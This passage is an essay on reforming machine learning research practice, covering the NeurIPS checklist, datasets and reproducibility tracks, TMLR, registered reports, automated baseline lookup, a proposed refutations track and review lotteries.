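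According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the NeurIPS checklist that year began by asking whether the main claims accurately reflected the paper's scope. This question covers the critics' complaint about validity, but an author who has overclaimed is unlikely to answer "no".

Recht (2025) is an outspoken opponent of the question about statistics. In *standard error of what now*, he traces its growth from a single line about error bars in 2021, which he calls "not the worst question in the world", to a longer set of rules about statistical significance that began in 2023. He thinks it is useful to check whether results vary between runs, but that the organisers went on to impose the habits of a less successful discipline. Pineau and colleagues' figures suggest that many authors had not accepted even the single line, since they marked error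 bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions in 2019. Some of those were theory papers, but only about 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject.

### New places to publish

Critics and dataset makers used to compete for space with researchers proposing new methods, and usually lost. At the language conferences Magnusson and colleagues studied, submissions that collected new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest. In 2021, Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology helped start a separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. He reports in *Benchmarking (in) AI research* that the 1,903 papers accepted in an earlier year included only 4 with new datasets and 10 with new benchmarks. The new track accepted 174 of almost 500 submissions in its first year.

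In return, authors had to document how they collected their data and keep it available. Some did not, and a number of the datasets have since disappeared. Since 2025 the track has required authors to host their data properly and supply a machine-readable description. Popular hosting sites now generate most of that description automatically.

The track's scope has also widened. NeurIPS (2026) renamed it "Evaluations & Datasets" and invited critiques of benchmarks, studies of saturation, and negative results, adding that a submission need not "beat a baseline". Papers that reproduce earlier work have their own track for the first time at the December 2026 conference in Sydney. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) traces this reproducibility track to a challenge that Joelle Pineau launched in 2018, which university courses often used as a student project. Authors must first get their paper into *Transactions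 on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022. The NeurIPS call for papers describes the arrangement as an experiment.

TMLR goes further than the tracks because its rules also apply to papers that propose new methods. Its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. A paper can be accepted without beating the best benchmark result, and an author with thin evidence can narrow the claim. TMLR papers can then appear at the big conferences, and they made up 64 of the 88 papers in the NeurIPS journal track for 2026. ICLR and ICML each allowed at most 150 journal papers in 2026, according to the NeurIPS website. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of papers that each conference accepts directly.

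ICML added a track for position papers in 2024. Authors have to argue for a change and answer objections, but they don't need a new method. Critiques by Diaz-Rodriguez and by Lotfi and colleagues appeared at ICML in 2026. ICLR also publishes critical blog posts because, it says, authors have "an incentive to oversell their results".

Criticism used to earn researchers little, and venues that publish critiques have made it more rewarding, but they require nothing new from the researchers being criticised. A main-track paper can still report a half-point lead in bold while another paper at the same conference shows that such leads are usually due to chance.

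### Two reforms that stalled

Facebook researchers launched Dynabench in 2020 to replace fixed tests, which lose their value once models score near the maximum or memorise the answers. People wrote questions meant to fool the best current model, other people checked them, and the successful questions became the next round's test. Developers had to upload their models for the site to score. The design addressed both problems, but fixed tests remained the norm. Each round needed people to write questions, and scores from different rounds were not comparable, so researchers could not reuse earlier results in their comparison tables. Questions that fool one model may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Chatbot Arena, which also collects new questions continuously, became much more widely used. Its visitors get free use of chatbots, and its scores put old and new models on one scale.

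Researchers have only partly adopted the practice of reporting computation. Since about 2019, some have asked for papers to state how much computation a method needs, so that readers can tell whether a better result comes from a better idea or from more computation. Authors now often name their equipment, but that alone does not show how much computation they used. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, only 29.8% of submissions without code reported the equipment, the running time and the model's number of adjustable values, and 21.2% reported none of the three. These figures rely on the authors' own answers, so the true share reporting all three is probably lower. A full account would also include failed runs and the hours spent tuning each method. It could reveal that the new method got a hundred times as much tuning as the baseline, which critics of weak baselines want to know but authors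 have little reason to publish. Companies also tend to keep such figures secret.

### Rules that a conference could enforce

Eleven medical journals changed how clinical trials begin by refusing to publish unregistered ones. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could do something similar. They may be better placed than the journals were, because they receive so many submissions that losing the authors put off by a stricter rule would hardly affect them.

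NeurIPS already refuses papers on formal grounds. Organisers reject any submission that lacks a checklist before it reaches review, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In the evaluations track, papers can also be rejected if reviewers cannot open the data or code, and NeurIPS (2026) now requires dataset authors to describe how they made the data and what its limits are. Staff or software can spot most of these violations quickly. They could also check that submissions include each model's answer to every test item, though they could not spot a badly tuned baseline. With those answers, any reader could run a paired significance test in minutes. Such a rule would take little effort compared with trial registration, but it threatens a paper's main claim in a way that registration did not.

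Conferences have limited power over the field. About 80% of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers from 2022 to 2024 are also on arXiv, where authors post papers without peer review, so a rejected paper can still find readers and users. Companies announce their most important models in reports that they don't submit to conferences. A strict rule would therefore mostly affect students and academics, who need conference papers to get jobs, and not the largest laboratories. Organisers are also volunteers who change from year to year, which makes it hard to keep an unpopular rule in place.

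The sites that store datasets could also set conditions for what they host. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, want them to require documentation, number each version and mark flawed datasets clearly. Several of these researchers work on the University of California collection, where a dataset on German borrowers shows why this would help. Its documentation mislabelled categories for eight variables. For instance, the code listed as renting meant living rent-free. Ulrike Groemping donated a corrected version in 2019, but researchers have widely used the original. Some repositories object that their job is to store datasets, not to judge them. Researchers who have already downloaded a withdrawn dataset can also go on using it.

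### Accepting papers before the results

Psychology's registered reports cut the share of positive results by more than half, and machine learning has tried the same idea. Workshops at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed proposals that set out the question, method and comparisons before authors ran the experiments. Authors then had to publish whatever they found. The main tracks did not adopt this format, and the tracks that NeurIPS opened to submissions in 2026 all review finished work.

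The conference calendar is one obstacle to accepting papers before their results are known, since this needs two rounds of review and conferences struggle to staff one. A deeper problem is that nobody can tell whether researchers have already run the experiment. A medical trial takes years and involves a hospital, so it is hard to finish one in secret before registering it, but a machine learning researcher can try ideas on a public test set overnight and, the next morning, register the one that worked. Registration would work better where someone else keeps the test data, as the government scorer did in DARPA's contests, because researchers could not know their scores before registering.

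Many researchers would also object to losing the quick feedback that Donoho credits for the field's progress. Registered reports are better suited to studies where trial and error matters less, such as planned comparisons of existing methods or tests of an explanation. Researchers could use them there without slowing anyone else, and the main obstacle is the lack of a prestigious venue that accepts them.

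### Checking results before publication

Leading economics journals run a paper's code before publishing it. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers could choose whether to look at the code. It was available for 5,298 reviews, and reviewers looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. After the conference had made its decisions, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers, and 84 of their reports were reviewed.

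If ICLR accepts a third of its 2027 submissions and each check takes one day, checking every accepted paper would take about 54 working years, compared with the 188 that reviewers spent on the reviews. The conference would have to pay people to do the checks, as the economists do, and find the computers. It could cut the cost by checking only a random sample, but final acceptance would have to depend on the result. Otherwise a failed check might change nothing, because the big conferences generally cannot make authors withdraw an accepted paper.

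Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard in 2019 to asking for code. Some data is confidential, some software belongs to companies, and some experiments need more computers than any reviewer has. They replied that most industry authors did release code by the final version, and that others rebuilt two famous large systems within months, but these answers do not apply to today's largest models. They also conceded that running a paper's original code can repeat its mistakes.

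Language models could do some of the checking, and NeurIPS has tried them on a simpler task. In 2024 it offered authors an assistant that compared their checklist answers with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors who used it more than once changed their answers in 39 of 40 cases, according to an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, and often made them much longer. When the organisers tried to fool the assistant, they raised its rating on 14 of 15 questions by rewriting the answer without changing the paper. In their NeurIPS account, the organisers emphasised that they had designed it to help authors, and that using it to verify papers would encourage such tricks.

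*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented the results could answer "yes" to every question. An assistant can tell that a paper reports error bars but not that they came from real runs. The paper proposes requiring results whose authors cannot later deny how they got them. That would catch fraud, but not a badly tuned baseline that is truthfully recorded. Models that install and run code could help more by rerunning the baselines, and the new reproducibility track invites studies that use them this way.

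### Looking up the best baseline

Geneticists gave up candidate-gene studies once genotyping chips offered a better and affordable method. For critics of weak baselines, the closest equivalent is software that reads results tables. In the system that Ritzert built for graph learning, language models find the tables in a paper, match each column to a dataset and store every result. The website then shows a paper's results beside the three best scores known for the same dataset and adds standard baselines that the paper left out. A reviewer who would have needed weeks to tune a rival method can see in a minute whether someone else has already reported a better score with it.

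The system can process the whole collection in only about three days on two graphics cards, and the plan is to add new papers every week. Models can now copy numbers accurately. In one test, six models read a table of 26 results and made no errors in the numbers they extracted, although three of them left out nine rows.

Deciding which results are comparable is much harder, even for people. Two papers may use the same dataset but different training data or settings, and the software can wrongly flag the difference as a weak baseline. An author could fairly object to a rejection based on such evidence, so for now the software is better suited to suggesting questions for reviewers than to deciding whether a paper should be rejected. It also works only for papers whose source files are public, and it finds only weak baselines that another team has already improved on. It misses an old method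 that everyone neglects, because the database then contains the same poor scores as the papers.

Still, this reform doesn't require anyone's permission. If authors know that reviewers can look up the best score, they have a reason to look it up first, which checklist questions have never given them.

### Public embarrassment and a track for refutations

Psychologists changed their practices after a project reproduced only 36% of their findings. Machine learning has had embarrassments too, including Agarwal and colleagues' critique of reinforcement learning research and an independent analysis that found at least 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers citing works that do not exist. Jessica Hullman's sarcastically titled post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) describes the ensuing argument about whether conferences should retract such papers or allow corrections.

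None of these has shaken the whole field, partly because the field's products obviously work. The closest equivalent to psychology's 36% is also milder. Edward Raff tried to re-create the methods of 255 papers from their descriptions and succeeded with 63.5%. He succeeded with 85% of the papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors did not reply. Pineau and colleagues take this as a sign that machine learning's problem may be poor reporting more than false results, though authors with sound results may also have been more willing to help. A test of whether the claimed improvements hold up against a well-tuned baseline would be more damaging, but nobody has organised one on the scale of the psychologists' project.

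To make corrections more regular, Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford and colleagues propose in *Position* (2025) that the main conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as their other tracks. Researchers could criticise other people's papers or their own, and the criticised authors would take part in the review. A conference would try out the format first. Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that reviewers have only weeks to judge a paper, while a serious flaw can take much longer to find and prove.

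Their examples show how critiques fare without such a track. A 2024 paper claimed that a new training procedure beat the usual one, but Keller Jordan found that the usual one had been poorly tuned. Jordan reported this only on social media, explaining that the field would not value a publication about it. The online journal Distill did publish a critique of a well-known paper, but the critique received 2% as many citations as the original.

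Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for their proposal is anecdotal and that each story probably has another side. Several of the disputes are also their own. For example, they cite a prize-winning paper that one of them, Francesco Orabona, had criticised, arguing that its main contribution was eight years old. The proposed track could attract easy attacks on inexperienced authors, and giving criticised authors a part in the review invites them to defend their work from within it. The track may not change what other researchers cite either, since refutations elsewhere have had little effect on how often the refuted papers are cited. Recht's view of papers as proposals for shared software suggests another objection, that researchers stop using a method once they find it doesn't work, whether or not anyone has refuted it. This holds for methods people try to use,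 but much less for claims they can't test that way, such as "this model understands language".

NeurIPS now takes critiques of benchmarks in its evaluations track and failed replications in its reproducibility track, but a paper that points out a wrong proof or a false claim of originality fits neither.

### Changing how committees choose

The remaining proposals would change how conferences decide which papers to accept. Lotfi and colleagues observe that reviewers judge papers on several qualities and then combine these judgments into one ranking. If one paper scores 9 for novelty and 4 for performance, and another scores 7 for both, the second has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. A conference that ranked papers separately on each quality and accepted the best from each list could accept the first paper as well.

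One objection is that this scheme would shelter unproductive work. Its proponents reply that every paper would still have to excel at something, and that support for unusual ideas could have a time limit. A more serious worry comes from psychology, where journals' preference for novelty produced a literature full of surprising findings that did not hold up. The scheme would also fail to reward careful work, because an author who spent a week tuning the baselines would rank no higher on novelty and probably lower on performance. It would answer critics of the field's direction, but to satisfy the other critics it would need a third list that ranks papers on rigour.

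Lotfi and colleagues also suggest that committees draw lots among papers of nearly equal merit, as some research funders do. They argue that chance is better than a shared bias, because if most reviewers use benchmark scores as a shortcut, they err in the same direction, whereas a lottery gives an unconventional paper the same chance as the others in the draw. The change would be smaller than it sounds, since the decision on a paper at ICLR's cutoff is already close to a coin toss.

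Authors may still resent an open lottery more than a hidden one, and employers would have to admit that acceptance is partly luck. Whether a lottery improves research depends on how papers enter the draw. In a follow-up to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, lotteries reduced false findings when funders first screened out proposals with weak methods. A conference could similarly screen papers for adequate seeds and baselines and for narrower claims, but its reviewers would have to judge the things they now find hardest to check.
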